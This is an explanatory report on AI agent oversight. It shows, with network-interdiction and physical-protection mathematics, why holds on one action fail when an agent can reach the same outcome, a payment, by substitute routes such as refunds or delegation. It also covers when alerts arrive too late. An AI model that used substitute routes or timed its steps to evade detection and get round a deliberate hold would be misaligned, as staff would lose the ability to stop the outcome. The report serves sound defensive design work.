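# Why delaying one route does not delay the outcome: substitute routes and the coverage requirement

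## Delays, routes and outcomes

A compulsory delay is a wait that a rule or a piece of software imposes between the start of a step and the moment it takes effect. It is meant to give people notice and time to act, and whether it succeeds depends on what the person or machine under the delay could do instead. Suppose a company leaves its purchasing to an AI agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps. The agent can get money to a supplier in four ways: using the payment tool takes 5 minutes, issuing a refund takes 40 minutes, changing a standing order takes 3 hours, and sending a request to a second agent with its own spending authority takes 6 hours. The company worries about mistaken payments, so it puts a 24-hour hold on the payment tool but leaves the other three routes unchanged.

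The example is invented, but agents already handle refunds and approve spending in working businesses, according to *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a design for software that authorizes each of an agent's actions before it runs.

### The terms

The *outcome* is the state of the world that the company wants to delay. Here, it is that money has left the company's account for the supplier. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a framework for measuring what an agent system has the power to bring about, gives each outcome a completion criterion, which distinguishes it from the steps that lead to it. In the paper's banking example, the criterion is that compensation has arrived in the client's account; requesting and approving the payment only contribute to the outcome. A company that defined its outcome as "the payment tool has run" would conclude that its hold had worked even if the money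 had left by another route.

A *route* is a sequence of actions that ends in the outcome. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) similarly describes what an agent does on a task as a path of discrete steps, and counts delegation to another agent as a step. The request to the second agent is therefore also a route, even though the first agent never handles the money. A *substitute route* is another route to the same outcome that is open when the first is delayed or blocked.

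*Response time* is the time people need, once alerted, to understand what is happening and stop it. If the finance staff need two hours, a longer hold does not change that, because response time depends on the staff and their procedures. A *gate* is a point at which software or a person can hold a step, refuse it or send it for review. The 24-hour hold takes place at a gate on the payment tool.

*Coverage* means that no route the agent can use reaches the outcome in less than the response time. Let R be the set of usable routes, t(r) the time from the alert to the outcome on route r, including any delay on that route, and T the response time. Coverage holds when t(r) ≥ T for every r in R. The results below for the example assume, generously, that an alert reaches the staff at the agent's first step on any route.

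| Route | Time without the hold | Time with the hold | At least two hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment tool | 5 minutes | 24 hours 5 minutes | Yes |
| Refund | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | No |
| Changed standing order | 3 hours | 3 hours | Yes |
| Second agent | 6 hours | 6 hours | Yes |

Coverage fails only because of the refund, and an 80-minute wait on refunds would fix it. Coverage also depends on how quickly staff can respond. If they could react within half an hour, the hold on the payment tool would be enough by itself, because that was the only route too fast for them. If they needed a full eight-hour working day, three routes would be open. Coverage therefore requires a delay only on routes that would otherwise finish before staff can respond.

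Building security uses a concept closely related to coverage, called balance. Wyss, in *Quantifying the Degree of Balance in Physical Protection Systems*, written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, calls protection balanced when every pathway to an intruder's goal is about equally difficult. A site with equally flimsy doors and windows is balanced but lacks coverage, while the example above could have coverage without balance, with one route at two hours and another at a day. Wyss's way of rating a site is closer to coverage. He assumes an intelligent intruder who knows the protection system, so he considers it reasonable to judge the whole site by its weakest path. *Physical Protection 101* (2008), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, states that detection, assessment and response together must take less time than the delay, and that only delay after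 detection counts.

Work on agents has begun to use the word "coverage" too. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) presents a method for deciding whether an agent may pursue goals it has set for itself. The paper concedes that the method protects nothing outside the interface it runs on, so anyone who deploys it must carry out a "coverage analysis for effect paths".

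### Delay, ban and approval

A ban stops a step permanently, an approval requirement stops it until someone agrees, and a delay stops it for a fixed time, after which it goes ahead unless someone has objected. If nobody responds, the step therefore goes ahead under a delay but not under an approval requirement.

American merger review is an example of a delay. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, the parties to certain large mergers must notify the government and then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy. If the agencies take no action in that time, the parties may close the deal. An agency can extend the wait by demanding more information, but it has to go to court to stop the merger. The government can also challenge a merger after it has closed, but *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF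 Kramer, points out that the review exists to avoid the difficulty of taking a completed merger apart.

OpenZeppelin's *Timelock*, a component for programs that run on a blockchain, enforces a minimum wait between scheduling a privileged operation and executing it, so that users have "a window to react". A separate role can cancel the operation. In the documentation's example, the wait is 24 hours, and the operation expires if nobody executes it within a further seven days. The timelock also covers changes to the minimum wait itself. Otherwise an administrator could use a substitute route, cutting the wait to nothing and then acting immediately.

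Other writers use different terms for these distinctions. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) uses "delay" for both a wait of fixed duration and a wait until another agent acknowledges the action. The second is an approval requirement in this report's terms. The "defer" decision in Fatmi's design is also an approval requirement, because it holds an action until a human rules on it.

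One reason to choose a delay over a stricter approval requirement is that reviewers have limited attention. Kaptein and colleagues observe that a fleet of agents generates more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a reviewer given too much context under time pressure may approve requests without really checking them. A delay calls for a decision only in the cases someone wants to stop. But it depends on somebody watching, because a 24-hour hold that alerts nobody just makes the payment a day late. Fatmi also describes a mismatch of pace, in which agents produce proposals at machine speed while audits, reviews and approvals run at human speed. A delay slows the agent to a pace at which people can take part, but only on the steps it applies to.

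### The coverage argument

The argument against the company's hold can now be set out in full.

1. People need a response time T, counted from the alert, to stop the outcome.
2. A delay on one route keeps that route from reaching the outcome within T.
3. At least one other route reaches the outcome in less than T. (*Substitutes exist.*)
4. The agent can find that route and carry it out. (*The agent can use them.*)
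5. With the first route delayed, the agent takes the other one. (*It will.*)
6. Therefore the outcome occurs before people can stop it.

The first two premises describe the situation. If premise 3, 4 or 5 is false, the conclusion does not follow. The conclusion is narrower than the slogan that delaying one route does not delay the outcome. In the example, the hold postpones the earliest possible payment from 5 minutes to 40, but it does not give the staff their two hours.

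Anyone who defends the hold on the basis of coverage has to account for every route the agent can use, because a critic needs to find only one fast route. The defender therefore needs a complete list of routes.

Chen and colleagues provide measurements relevant to premise 3. They examined three coding agents in 13 configurations against a list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder. One agent, OpenCode, has a planning mode that restricts its ordinary file-editing interface, yet it could bring about the same 537 outcomes in that mode as in its unrestricted mode, all without a second participant's consent. The planning mode of another agent, Gemini CLI, removes an entry point that most of its routes relied on, and it could bring about only 76 outcomes in that mode, compared with 552 in its other modes. This is good evidence that substitutes are common in real systems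 and that similar-looking restrictions can differ enormously in effect. It does not settle premise 3 for any particular delay, because the study counted which outcomes are reachable but did not measure how long they take, and a substitute that takes a week does not threaten a response that takes two hours.

Premise 4 concerns *capability*, meaning how many routes an agent can find and carry out, and how fast. An agent can't use a route it never discovers. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of planning in large collections of tools, blocks tools that a task requires. To succeed, the agent has to notice the disruption, avoid relying on corrupted results and re-plan using the remaining paths. An agent may lack these skills, so premise 4 has to be checked for each agent, and again when the agent improves.

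Premise 5 concerns *disposition*, or whether an agent uses a substitute route available to it, and it does not require malice. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to stop, treats a tool's failure as a reason to stop only if every path to the goal requires that tool. If the tool for forwarding an email is broken but the agent can read the message and send it afresh, the correct behavior in the test is to do so, and most users would want the same. A purchasing agent that meets a hold and turns to the refund may be applying a habit that serves its users well when a tool is merely broken. Unlike a breakdown, however, a hold is deliberate, and the agent has to recognize this and give it weight.

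Unlike a ban, a delay also leaves the agent the option of waiting. An agent with no deadline might simply wait the 24 hours, so premise 5 seems less secure for delays than for bans.

Operations research shows most clearly how much depends on the last two premises, because there the problem has a mathematical form. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (2018) defines shortest-path interdiction as a problem with two parties. One removes links from a network, within a budget, to make the shortest remaining path between two points as long as possible. The other, the evader, takes that path. This definition assumes premises 4 and 5 in their strongest form. *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader* (2010) relaxes them: the evader takes each path with some probability, which may depend on what has been blocked, and the standard problem becomes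 the special case in which the evader takes only shortest paths. The paper includes a small network where planning against an evader that always takes the shortest path leads to a poor choice of which link to block. Likewise, a purchasing agent that nearly always uses the payment tool, and waits when told to wait, would make the company's hold fairly effective in practice. But the staff would then be relying on the agent's habits and would not have coverage.

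The argument has no single author and appears in computer security as the principle of complete mediation, in physical protection as balanced protection, in operations research as interdiction, and in AI alignment as *Nearest unblocked strategy*.

### Gating an action and gating an outcome

The company's hold is an *action-level gate*, which is triggered by the kind of action the agent attempts. Most access control works this way. In Kaptein and colleagues' formal account, ordinary access control checks who the agent is and whether the type of action is on its permitted list, but ignores the content of the action and everything the agent did before. They warn that constraints can push agents onto alternative paths that nobody anticipated.

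An *outcome-level gate* responds to the result about to occur, whichever action leads to it. The company could hold any transfer of money to the supplier for 24 hours, however it came about. All four routes would then take at least a day, and coverage would hold without anyone listing the routes in advance. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), a design for linking the security controls around an agent, defines two actions as effect-equivalent when they have the same effects, even if they use different tools and look nothing alike. It requires a control to cover the whole class of equivalent actions, not just one tool name. For the purchasing agent, the payment, the refund and the changed standing order fall into one class.

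The difficulty is then recognizing the outcome. This problem has existed in merger law for decades, because the waiting period applies to transactions above certain sizes and a buyer can split a transaction into pieces. Under the FTC (2010) rules, the law applies to the substance of the deal, regardless of any device adopted to avoid the filing duty. In one of the rules' examples, the owner of a chain of twenty hardware stores, each a separate company, sells the chain through five $12 million contracts on successive days. Each contract falls below the $50 million threshold, but the rules treat the five as one sale, so the parties have to file and wait.

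A rule that judges deals by their substance still needs a settled view of what that substance is. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a designer of AI chips, and hired its founder and many of its key staff. Neither a non-exclusive licence nor a round of hiring requires a filing, so there was no waiting period. The Justice Department has been examining whether the companies chose this structure to avoid review, according to a New York Times report summarized in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). The law firm HSF Kramer argues that the avoidance rule should not reach such deals without some sign of subterfuge, since Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. Two US senators had already argued, in a letter to Nvidia, that the licence is worth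 much less to anyone else once the engineers have gone. The licence and the hiring may have been a route to the outcome that the waiting period is meant to delay if that outcome is the loss of an effective competitor, but not if it is one company's acquisition of another.

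## How much time a partial delay buys

The 24-hour hold on the payment tool delays the earliest possible payment by only 35 minutes, from 5 minutes to 40. A simple network model explains why the resulting delay is so much shorter than the hold and helps identify which further delays are worth adding.

In the model, each situation the agent can be in is a point, and each step it can take is an arrow, or *arc*, from one point to another. One point is the start, another is the outcome, and a route is a chain of arcs from the start to the outcome. Each arc a has a time c(a), and a route takes the sum of the times on its arcs. The outcome can occur as soon as the fastest usable route finishes:

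D = the minimum of t(r) over all routes r in R, where t(r) is the sum of c(a) over the arcs of r

Coverage requires t(r) ≥ T for every usable route, which is the same as requiring D ≥ T. The second form is easier to check because D can be calculated without listing the routes. A process with 20 stages and two ways through each has more than a million routes but only 40 arcs, and standard shortest-path algorithms find the fastest route by working through the arcs. A defender therefore needs to list only the arcs, but the list has to be complete because a missing arc can make D look longer than it is.

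Each arc's time should be the shortest its step can take. If refunds usually need 40 minutes but occasionally clear in 10, the staff can count on only 10. The model also assumes the steps of a route run one after another.

### What one delay is worth

Suppose the company delays one step on the fastest route by d. Every route either uses that step or avoids it. The routes that use it all become slower by d, so the fastest of them now takes D + d. The routes that avoid it take as long as before; let A be the time of the fastest of these. The outcome can now occur at D + d or at A, whichever is sooner, and subtracting the original D gives the gain:

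gain = min(d, A − D)

For the payment tool, d is 24 hours, D is 5 minutes and A is 40 minutes, so the gain is 35 minutes. A 35-minute hold would have gained the same amount. The other 23 hours and 25 minutes delay legitimate payments without further postponing the earliest possible payment. Delaying refunds alone would gain nothing, because the payment tool would still finish in 5 minutes. If all routes share the delayed step, A is infinite and the gain is the full d, which is the advantage of putting a gate on a shared step.

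Economics uses the same gap to measure the value of a link. In *Vickrey Prices and Shortest Paths*, Hershberger and Suri define a network link's value to someone sending data along the shortest path as the length of the shortest path without the link minus the length with it. By that measure, the payment tool's value to the agent is 35 minutes, and a delay on the tool can't slow the agent by more than that. The obvious way to calculate these values is to remove each link of the shortest path in turn and find the shortest path again. For networks whose links run in both directions, Hershberger and Suri obtain all the values in about the time of one shortest-path calculation. Even the obvious method takes little computation for a network of modest size, so a company could calculate the most time each delay might gain before installing any of them.

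A delay never gains more time than the gap between the delayed route and its fastest substitute. A single delay achieves coverage when d is at least T − D and A is at least T. If the finance staff needed half an hour, a 25-minute hold on payments would meet both conditions. But they need two hours, and the fastest substitute takes only 40 minutes (A), so no hold on payments would be enough, however long it lasted.

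The formula assumes that the agent already knows about the hold and starts on the refund at once. An agent that first submits a payment and finds it on hold loses time before it turns to refunds. In a deployed system the real gain may therefore be a little larger than 35 minutes, but only until the agent has learned about the hold.

### Which routes need a delay

If the company also puts a 24-hour hold on refunds, the changed standing order becomes the fastest route and the earliest payment moves to 3 hours, which is long enough for staff who need 2 hours. The table continues the sequence.

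| Routes with a 24-hour hold | Earliest payment | Gain from the latest hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes | – |
| Payment tool | 40 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Payment tool and refunds | 3 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Payment tool, refunds and standing orders | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| All four routes | 24 hours 5 minutes | 18 hours 5 minutes |

Suppose the reviewers need 4 hours to respond. They need the first three holds but not the fourth, because the route through the second agent already takes 6 hours. The common advice to delay every route should therefore be to delay every usable route that is faster than the response time. The difference matters to a company if each extra gate would slow its legitimate business.

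The holds can also be much shorter than a day. Each route needs a delay of only T − t(r), the amount by which it is too fast. For a response time of 4 hours, that is 235 minutes on payments, 200 on refunds and 60 on standing orders, or 8 hours 15 minutes in total. The three 24-hour holds total 72 hours and give the reviewers 6 hours.

### How many gates it takes

The four routes in the example have no step in common, so each route that is too fast needs its own gate. Suppose instead that a refund and a changed standing order both begin with an edit to the supplier's bank details. One gate on that edit would slow both routes. The company would then need three gates instead of four to stop every route completely, one each on the payment tool, the edit and the request to the second agent.

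A set of arcs that includes at least one from every route is a *cut*. Karl Menger proved a theorem about the smallest possible cut in 1927, and *Menger's Paths with Minimum Mergings* (Han, 2008) gives it in the form needed here. The smallest number of arcs whose removal destroys every route equals the largest number of routes that share no arc. Three routes with no arc in common therefore need at least three gates. Less obviously, if no more than three such routes exist, three well-placed gates always suffice.

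Menger's theorem can settle an argument about whether a company has enough gates. A critic who finds three routes, no two of which share a step, has proved that two gates cannot block every route. A defender who finds three gates that together cover every route has proved that no four separate routes exist. Gates may also differ in cost. Baier, Erlebach and colleagues recount in *Length-Bounded Cuts and Flows* that later work extended the theorem to networks whose arcs have different capacities, and supplied algorithms for finding the smallest cut. If each arc's capacity represents the cost of a gate on it, those algorithms find the cheapest set of gates that covers every route.

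Coverage requires only a *length-bounded cut*, a set of arcs that includes at least one from every route up to a certain length. Here the relevant routes are those shorter than T, so slower routes can stay open. A gate that holds a step for at least T works as well as removing the arc. A length-bounded cut never takes more gates than a full cut, but Menger's equality no longer applies.

For example, an agent might have to complete three stages in order, each with a fast way that takes one step and a slow way that takes two. Each step takes an hour. The staff need 5 hours, so four of the eight possible routes finish too soon: the one that is fast throughout (3 hours) and the three with one slow stage (4 hours). Any two of these four share a step, because two routes with no common step would go different ways at every stage. Between them they would take the slow way three times, so one of them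 would take it at least twice and need at least 5 hours.

The company needs two gates, for example on the fast steps of the first two stages. Wherever it puts a single gate, the agent can go the other way through that stage and still finish within 4 hours. A critic who looks for separate fast routes finds only one, so one gate would be enough if Menger's equality held for short routes.

*How quickly can you pack short paths?* (2024) credits Adámek and Koubek with discovering that the equality between flows and cuts fails under a length limit, and Lovász and colleagues with the corresponding result for Menger's theorem. The gap can be much larger than two gates against one. Baier and colleagues construct networks with 2k shortcuts in which every sufficiently short route has to use at least k of them, so at most two such routes can be completely separate. Yet the smallest length-bounded cut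 contains a number of arcs proportional to k. In a network of n points, the ratio of the cut's size to the number of separate routes can grow in proportion to n^(2/3), and Baier and colleagues prove that it can grow no faster. For 1,000 points, n^(2/3) is 100, before allowing for a constant factor. These networks are artificial, and there is no particular reason to think that an agent's tools would resemble them, but they show that counting separate fast routes cannot be a general method for setting the number of gates.

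Finding the smallest length-bounded cut is also *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known one. Baier and colleagues show that even getting within about 14% of the smallest number of arcs is NP-hard when the limit on a route is four steps or more. *On Polynomial-Time Combinatorial Algorithms for Maximum L-Bounded Flow* (Altmanová, Kolman and Voborník, 2019) surveys other results. One is that no efficient method can guarantee a cut within any constant factor of the smallest, if a widely used assumption called the Unique Games Conjecture is true. Another is that even counting the short routes that have no arc in common is NP-hard when the limit is six steps or more.

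Checking an existing plan is still easy. The company can add the plan's delays to the arcs, calculate D once and compare it with T. Finding the cheapest plan that passes this check is hard.

### Placing delays on a budget

A company may have a fixed budget and want as much time as it can get. Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, treat this as shortest-path interdiction, the contest with an evader described earlier, and let the interdictor lengthen arcs as well as remove them. Yeh (2026), in *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction*, writes the problem compactly:

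maximize over x the minimum over y of Σ (c(a) + d(a)·x(a))·y(a), subject to Σ r(a)·x(a) ≤ B

Here x(a) is 1 if the interdictor delays arc a and 0 otherwise, d(a) is the length of that delay, r(a) is its cost, and B is the budget. The evader chooses y, where y(a) is 1 if arc a is on the chosen route and 0 otherwise. The inner minimum is D with the delays in place, so the interdictor seeks the set of delays within the budget that makes D as large as possible.

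The formulation has one optimization inside another, but a standard technique removes the inner one. It assigns each point i in the network a number π(i), with 0 at the start, and requires that for every arc from i to j, π(j) exceed π(i) by no more than the arc's time, including any delay. The largest possible value of π at the outcome is then exactly D. The interdictor can therefore choose the delays and the numbers together, in a single problem that ordinary optimization software can handle.

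Israeli and Wood also developed methods that break the problem into parts, and found them orders of magnitude faster than the direct approach. One such method builds a list of routes, adding each only when it becomes relevant. Suppose the company can place two 24-hour holds and starts with only the payment tool on its list. It places a hold there and looks for the fastest remaining route, which is the refund. It adds the refund to the list, holds both routes, and searches again, finding the standing order at 3 hours. No choice of two holds can do better than 3 hours against those three routes, so the company can stop searching. The second agent's route never enters the list, because it is never the fastest.

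The budgeted problem is NP-hard too, as Yeh notes. When gates remove arcs outright, it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction above half of the best achievable time. These results cover the worst case, and moderate networks are often manageable. Yeh tested an exact method on grid-shaped networks, in a version where the interdictor can act on both points and arcs. The software found a plan for each of the 18 smaller layouts and proved that it made the shortest path as long as possible, taking no more than ten seconds for 17 of them. It also found good plans for the larger layouts but ran out of time before it could prove them optimal. A company with a few dozen kinds of steps could probably find its best plan exactly, if it knew the steps and their times.

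Much of the difficulty comes from treating each delay as all or nothing. Fulkerson and Harding (1977), in *Maximizing the minimum source-sink path subject to a budget constraint*, study a planner who can lengthen any arc by any amount, at a fixed price per unit. They show that this version is equivalent to a minimum-cost flow problem, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently. According to Yeh, the optimal plan makes a family of routes tie for fastest.

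In the purchasing example, if a minute of delay is equally hard to add on every route, the first 35 minutes should all go on payments. Payments and refunds then both take 40 minutes, so any further delay has to be added to both, and raising the pair to 3 hours takes another 280 minutes. The standing order also takes 3 hours, so each minute gained after that requires three minutes of added delay, one on each route. Reaching 4 hours takes 180 more, for a total of 495 minutes, the same 8 hours 15 minutes as before. If refunds and standing orders both began with the edit to the bank details, a delay on that edit would count for both routes, and the total would fall to 435 minutes.

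This partly supports what Wyss calls balanced protection. The best plan makes the three fast routes equally slow but adds no delay to the second agent's route, which still takes 6 hours. Making all the routes equally slow would take more resources without helping reviewers who need 4 hours.

### When one delay makes another worth more

When delays can be finely adjusted, each extra minute gained requires more added delay as more routes become equally fast. In the table of 24-hour holds, by contrast, each hold gains more time than the one before. This is because 23 hours and 25 minutes of a 24-hour hold on payments have no effect while refunds are quick, and a hold on refunds makes some of that time effective.

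The two holds are therefore complements. Alone, the hold on payments gains 35 minutes and the hold on refunds gains nothing, but together they gain 2 hours and 55 minutes. The mathematical term for this is *supermodularity*. Let D(X) be the time of the fastest route when the holds in set X are in force. D is supermodular if, for any two sets X and Y,

D(X) + D(Y) ≤ D(X ∪ Y) + D(X ∩ Y)

If X is the payment hold and Y is the refund hold, the left side is 40 + 5 minutes and the right side is 180 + 5 minutes. The inequality means that adding a hold gains at least as much time when other holds are already in place as it would without them. If the inequality is reversed, D is *submodular*, and adding a hold gains at most as much time with others in place as it would without them.

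Which of the two applies depends on where the delays are in the network. Zhou, Jiang and Shen (2026) prove an exact condition for the shortest-path problem in *Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction*. The condition concerns loops in the network, traced without regard to the direction of the arcs. The delays are supermodular, whatever the times on the arcs, if any two delayable arcs on the same loop always point in opposite directions around it, and submodular if they always point in the same direction.

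The payment and refund routes form such a loop, since both lead from the start to the outcome. Tracing it means following one route forward and the other backward, so their arcs point in opposite directions and the holds are complements. Two steps on the payment route, by contrast, point the same way. Suppose the payment tool prepares a payment and then releases it, and the company can hold either step for 30 minutes. The first hold moves the earliest payment from 5 minutes to 35. Adding the second moves it only to 40, because the refund is then faster. A second hold on the same route can therefore add very little.

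When both payment steps and refunds can be gated, the loop contains pairs of both kinds, so neither property holds for the whole set. The gates' effects on one another are still easy to follow. With a 24-hour hold on refunds, the second payment hold adds its full 30 minutes instead of 5. Zhou and colleagues also show that planners can drop an arc from the test if no fastest route uses it under any combination of delays, so very slow routes need not complicate the analysis.

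These properties also help with computation. Zhou and colleagues used supermodularity in a related interdiction problem, about shipping goods at the lowest cost, and found the best plan for a 7,388-point road network of Austin in under 300 seconds. A leading general-purpose solver reached its one-hour limit on a network of 1,603 points.

Complementary delays are easy to undervalue. A company that tested its holds one at a time would find that the hold on payments gained 35 minutes and the hold on refunds gained nothing, and might reasonably conclude that neither was worth the inconvenience. The problem is worse when the fastest routes are tied. Yeh gives an example with two routes of length 2, which share no intermediate point, and a third of length 3. Blocking one point on each of the two tied routes raises the shortest length to 3, but no action on a single intermediate point raises it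 at all, so testing the measures separately would show no benefit from any of them.

The best way to distribute delay across the routes is to create ties of this kind deliberately. In the 4-hour plan, payments, refunds and standing orders all finish at the same moment. Lengthening only one of the three waits therefore gains no time, but shortening any one brings the earliest possible payment forward by the same amount. If the company lets urgent refunds skip an hour of their wait, the earliest payment can happen after 3 hours instead of 4, and the reviewers no longer have enough time.

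## Detection, response and waiting periods that overlap

The calculations so far assume that the finance staff get an alert at the agent's first step and that each step on a route starts only after the previous one finishes. In practice, alerts can come later and steps can overlap, and either can leave the staff less time than the holds seem to provide.

Designers of security for nuclear sites have long had to deal with late alerts. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021) includes the rule mentioned earlier that only delay after detection counts. Rivera, Robinson and colleagues explain why in *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (2013). Nobody is on the way until someone detects the intruder, so until then the intruder can in theory spend any amount of time on each barrier.

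The same applies to the 24-hour hold on payments. If the payment tool notifies the staff when the hold begins, they have at least 24 hours to respond. If it notifies them when the hold ends, they have at most 5 minutes, even though the supplier waits equally long in both cases.

The IAEA defines the probability of detection as the probability that a sensor responds multiplied by the probability that someone assesses the alarm correctly. If a monitor flags 90% of mistaken payments and the staff recognize two-thirds of those as mistakes, the probability of detection is 0.6. Reducing false alarms can lower it further. One way to reduce them is to sound the alarm only when two different sensors both respond. If the sensors respond to a real problem with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, independently of each other, the alarm sounds with probability 0.72.

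### The last alarm that comes in time

An intruder can usually reach a target by many paths, and analysts map them with an *adversary sequence diagram*, a method taught in Rodriguez's *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model* (2007). The analyst divides the site into nested areas, from the land outside to the target. A layer of protection separates each area from the next, and the analyst lists every way through each layer, such as a door, a fence or a wall, with the detection and delay that each one provides. Rodriguez's sample site has six layers, with 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 ways through, which makes 72 paths to the target. A thief also has to get out and can combine any path in with any path out, so theft has 72² = 5,184 paths.

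Some paths skip an area, and the diagram shows this as a *jump*. In a variant of the sample site, the innermost enclosure shares a wall with the surrounding building, so an intruder can break through that wall without entering the room that normally lies between them. The shared wall adds 18 paths, all of which an analyst would miss by assuming that every intruder passes through every area.

The analyst then draws up a timeline for each path. Detection is *timely* if it happens early enough for the response to arrive before the intruder finishes. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) defines the *critical detection point* as the last sensor on a path at which the response time is still shorter than the time the intruder needs to finish. Rivera and colleagues explain how to find it by hand: the analyst starts at the end of the path and adds up the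 task times backwards until the total exceeds the response time. Only sensors up to that point count towards timely detection.

The *probability of interruption* is the chance that at least one timely sensor detects the intruder. With K timely sensors, where sensor i detects the intruder with probability p(i), it is

P = 1 − (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(K))

Each bracket is the chance that one sensor misses, so the product is the chance that they all do.

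The changed standing order, for example, takes 3 hours, and the staff need a little under 2 hours to respond. An automatic check at the start detects a harmful change with probability 0.5, and a later one does so with probability 0.8. The company can also add a one-hour hold, which by itself alerts nobody.

| Arrangement | Time left after the later check | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|---|
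| Later check 30 minutes in | 2 hours 30 minutes | 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 |
| Later check 90 minutes in | 1 hour 30 minutes | 0.5 |
| As above, with the hold after the later check | 2 hours 30 minutes | 0.9 |
| As above, with the hold before the later check | 1 hour 30 minutes | 0.5 |

With the hold, the route takes 4 hours no matter where the company places the hold, but the hold raises the probability of interruption only if it comes after the later check. Comparing D with T would not show this difference, because the comparison assumes that the alert comes at the start.

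The formula also assumes that the sensors fail independently. If the later check would catch everything the early one catches, the two together detect only 80% of harmful changes, even when both are in time. Two checks that read the same log might well overlap this way.

Response times are uncertain too. Rivera and colleagues describe a method called EASI, which multiplies the chance that each sensor is the first to detect the intruder by the chance that the response then arrives in time, and adds the results. If the staff had an even chance of stopping the payment after the later check, the probability of interruption would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. Responders who arrive in time may still fail to defeat the intruder, so the IAEA multiplies the probability of interruption by the probability that they succeed. Finance staff who spot a payment in time but have no authority to cancel it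 would fail at this stage.

According to Rivera and colleagues, an intruder may do best by avoiding detection up to the critical detection point and hurrying after it. A slower route can therefore be more dangerous than the fastest one. The request to the second agent, which takes 6 hours, seemed to need no hold, but the probability of interruption on that route is zero if staff get their first alert only when the second agent makes the payment, minutes before the money leaves. An alert at the original request would give them almost 6 hours to respond without adding any delay.

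### Balanced protection and worst-case times

The IAEA recommends the balanced protection described earlier, with comparably effective measures on every path. Balanced paths need not take the same time, because effectiveness includes detection. A path with one timely sensor that has a 0.9 probability of detection has the same probability of interruption as a path with two timely sensors at 0.5 and 0.8, even if one path takes twice as long. Because the weakest path sets the site's rating, raising one path's probability of interruption from 0.9 to 0.99 does not improve the rating while another path stays at 0.5.

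The rating depends heavily on the times analysts use. To be safe, they often assume that the intruder completes every task in close to the shortest time on record, that the responders are slow and that the sensors perform poorly. Rivera and colleagues object that these assumptions compound. An intruder might be exceptionally quick at one barrier but is unlikely to be that quick at all of them, so the total becomes less realistic with each task added. The total also depends on how analysts divide the work. The minimum time for breaching a wall with explosives may be much longer if they treat it as one task than if they add up the minimums for its six subtasks.

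Test data for seven barriers that together require 28 tasks illustrate the problem. The average task times add up to 3,227 seconds, or about 54 minutes. Halving the averages, a traditional way to allow for a highly skilled intruder, gives 1,614 seconds. In a statistical model, the median is 3,453 seconds, and the intruder has only a 2.5% chance of finishing in less than 2,295. A site that plans for 1,614 seconds is therefore paying for a response more than 11 minutes faster than even that unlikely case requires. The model's estimates are far less certain for slow intruders, with a 2.5% chance that the intruder takes more than 14,311 seconds, or almost 4 hours. Some of the tasks had been tested only once.

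This criticism probably applies less to software agents. A human intruder's slower tasks usually offset the exceptionally quick ones, so worst-case totals are unrealistic. But an agent's steps may all speed up together, for example when the company's systems are lightly loaded. Rivera and colleagues also note that test teams get faster with repetition, while a real intruder typically has one chance. A purchasing agent that makes payments every day is more like the test team. A company therefore has better reason than a nuclear site to plan around the shortest times it has observed.

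### Holds that run at the same time

Suppose the agent has to register a new supplier's bank details and raise a spending limit before it can pay the supplier. The company puts a 24-hour hold on each step. If the agent can start both steps at once, both holds end after 24 hours. They take 48 hours only if one step has to wait for the other. A company that added overlapping holds together would expect its staff to have 48 hours to respond, when they would have only 24.

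The shortest-path formula does not cover this case, because it treats a route as a single chain of steps. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project*, use a more general model, called project interdiction. A project consists of tasks, some of which cannot start until others finish, and it is complete when its longest chain of dependent tasks is complete. The project's manager may also have several ways to carry it out, and chooses the quickest. With c(a), d(a) and x(a) defined as before,

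D = the minimum over routes r of the maximum over chains q in r of Σ (c(a) + d(a)·x(a))

The agent needs only one route, hence the minimum, but it has to complete every chain on that route, hence the maximum.

When steps overlap, delaying one can have no effect even if no substitute route exists. The effect depends on the step's *slack*, which is how long it can be delayed before the whole route finishes later. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with five four-week tasks on the longest chain, each of which an outside power could delay by two weeks. Another task, which runs alongside them, takes 12 weeks and has 2 weeks of slack, and the outside power could delay it by 6 weeks. That delay would postpone the project by 4 weeks, twice as much as delaying any one task on the longest chain. Military planners who saw the problem typically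 assumed that the best targets were on the longest chain.

For a step with slack s that only the fastest route uses, the earlier formula for the gain from a delay d becomes

gain = min(max(d − s, 0), A − D)

where A is still the time of the fastest route that avoids the step. If the two steps for the new supplier normally take equally long, a 24-hour hold on one gives the other 24 hours of slack. A 24-hour hold on the other then gains nothing, and a 30-hour hold gains at most 6 hours.

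In the 2009 study, the project's manager can also spend resources to speed up tasks, which can win back some of the lost time. The case study has about 200 tasks and three alternative technologies for one stage of the work. One task that all three technologies require was a weak point at every level of effort the study considered. Brown and colleagues assume that the outside power learns which technology the manager has chosen before it has to act. Otherwise the manager could switch to a technology that had escaped interference. A company that sets its holds in advance doesn't know which alternative will be chosen, so it has to cover them all.

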